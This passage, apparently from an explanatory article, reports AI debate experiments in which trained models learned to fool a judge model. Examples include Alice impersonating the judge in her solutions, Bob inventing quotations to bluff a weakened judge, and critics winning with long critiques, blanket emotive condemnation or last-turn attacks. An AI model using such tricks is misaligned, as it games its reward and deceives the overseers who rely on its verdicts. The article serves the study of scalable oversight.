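| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the first and last rows, or 2.1 of the 4.7 percentage points. The gain is modest, and the 45 per cent figure is rough because the last row comes from a single training run.

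Without a critic, Alice's accuracy fell after its peak while her reward kept rising. To see why, Kenton and colleagues tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which would be 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that guessed. It declined steadily, so the judge was becoming easier to fool. With a critic, the correlation held steady for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off near its peak. Without a critic, a developer with no answer key would find it hard to know when to stop training, because they could not see when accuracy started to fall.

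The transcripts show how Alice won over the lone judge. She began adding remarks to her solutions, written as if the judge or Bob had made them. About nine in ten solutions contained such remarks 30 per cent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 per cent. She also used authoritative language and sometimes declared the problem flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice did not develop this impersonation when the debate included a critic, although she still took shortcuts.

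The rewards also overrode the debaters' instructions. In some runs, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, and once wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could read it. With training, she learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as before. Bob's usual instructions were to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because conceding earned him nothing.

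A rebuttal from Alice made no difference with the ordinary judge. The researchers also used a weaker judge, with its private reasoning turned off and its reply limited to fifty words. Bob learned to bluff this judge by inventing quotations from Alice's solution and claiming that she had misread the question, and the judge often believed him. Here, letting Alice reply kept the verdicts closer to the truth, even though she too resorted to capital letters and accusations. Software that checked quotations, like that in the experiments with hidden stories, could have caught some of the quotations Bob invented.

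### The critic who won by length

These results depend on limiting Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. According to Kenton and colleagues, Alice's accuracy collapsed in the early runs that Bob won by writing longer and longer critiques. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge this way by default, unless the rules prevent it.

Bob has an advantage because he can adapt his critique to the solution he has just read, while Alice has to prepare for every possible objection. Kenton and colleagues compare him to a defence lawyer, who should make the strongest possible case whether or not the client is guilty. They do not require Bob to be honest, because they keep only Alice's first answer, and a misleading critique does no harm if it still pushes her towards better solutions. The standard is different in a court or a disputation, where people have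 to live with the verdict.

The 150-word limit stops Bob from overwhelming the judge, but some errors take longer to explain, and Bob may then have no way to expose them. Two of the six conditions conflict here, because a rule that makes the judge harder to exploit also restricts what one side can say. Unlike the ban on criticising Christianity, though, a length limit does not single out any particular argument. The researchers also tried asking Alice for numbered steps and having the judge compare two solutions side by side. Neither prevented judge hacking, and the comparisons made it happen faster.

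In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train Bob alone. Bob learned fairly well to recognise whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when the reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. This may be because the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or too unlikely to change its initial judgment.

### Critics who learned to exploit the judge

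Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, with a less reassuring result. They trained a model on mathematics problems, with a critic and a weaker judge. The model in Alice's role gave more accurate solutions as training went on, but the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In a longer version of the debate, it sometimes agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in the final turn, when nobody could reply.

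Solutions were able to improve while the verdicts became worse because training can work with a harsh judge as long as correct solutions still earn more reward than incorrect ones. For example, a judge that accepts 20 per cent of correct solutions and 5 per cent of incorrect ones (invented numbers) is wrong about most correct solutions, but a model that tries several solutions to the same problem will still, on average, earn more reward for the correct ones. Once the critic can get every solution rejected, correct and incorrect solutions earn the same reward, and the model can no longer learn from the verdicts.

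Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to the difficulty of the problems. Wells and colleagues used an easier set, on which their model already scored close to the maximum at both solving problems and judging solutions. They then seem to have held the model back by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. A critic with little left to learn about finding real errors can improve only by becoming more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, so both Alice and Bob still had mathematics to learn.

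This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in their models, judges, training methods and limits on critiques, and nobody has varied these one at a time. Kenton and colleagues' early runs without a word limit also ended with a dominant critic. Both studies therefore found that a critic will exploit a weak judge if it can, but they reached different conclusions about whether a few simple restrictions are enough to prevent it.

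They also leave open whether the critic needs training at all. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on debate, tested this in 2026 with a cheaper substitute for training. It generated 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and 50 critiques of each solution, and then calculated what would happen if each side drew several of its attempts at random and used the one that the judge liked best. If the solutions are ranked from 1 for the least convincing to *N* for the most convincing, the chance that the best of *n* draws is the one with rank *k* is

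(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With ten draws from 50 solutions, the most convincing solution is selected about 18 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for a single draw. Increasing the number of draws, *n*, simulates more training.

On programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge liked best lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. Choosing the most damaging critiques as well made no measurable difference, which suggests that an untrained critic may be enough. Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite after early runs in which fixed critics did no better than no critic.

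The two findings may be compatible. Picking the best of a model's existing attempts cannot produce a trick that the model would never have tried, but training can gradually develop one that the model then uses on every problem. A fixed critic may therefore cope with selection but fail against training. Arcadia Alignment also warns that its problems may have been too easy for a better critic to matter, and that noise would have hidden small effects.

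### Why mathematics is a favourable case

Kenton and colleagues could see the judge failing because every problem had a known answer. Most of the work for which developers would want debate, such as judging a research plan or the quality of a long piece of software, has no known answer to check the verdict against, so the rising reward would look like success.

The judge can also check more of the argument when the subject is mathematics. If Bob says that a step is wrong, the judge can often redo the calculation. An objection that a research plan addresses the wrong question is much harder to test, and a confident tone may sway the judge more. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to detect in subjects where objections are harder to test.

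Their task was harder than it needed to be, because the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, not whether her reasoning was sound. A solution with a faulty step can still end in the correct number, so when Bob exposes a real error, the judge may have to solve the problem itself before it can vote. Debate might look better on a task where finding a flaw is enough to decide the vote.

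Another of their results suggests that judge hacking could spread easily to other tasks. When they trained a model on known answers, it did much better on the problems it had practised than on new ones. When they trained on the judge's votes instead, the gap in reward was much smaller, even with only a fifth of the data. They tentatively suggest that mathematical skills differ from problem to problem, while a trick that fools the judge on one problem may fool it on many others. A model could then pick up habits from a few tasks where the judge is easy to fool and use them everywhere.

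For tasks without answer keys, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with small models and treating the verdicts of a stronger model, kept out of the training, as correct. This would reveal tricks that fool only the weaker judge. If the stronger model had the same weakness, the tricks would fool it too, and the hacking would look like an improvement.
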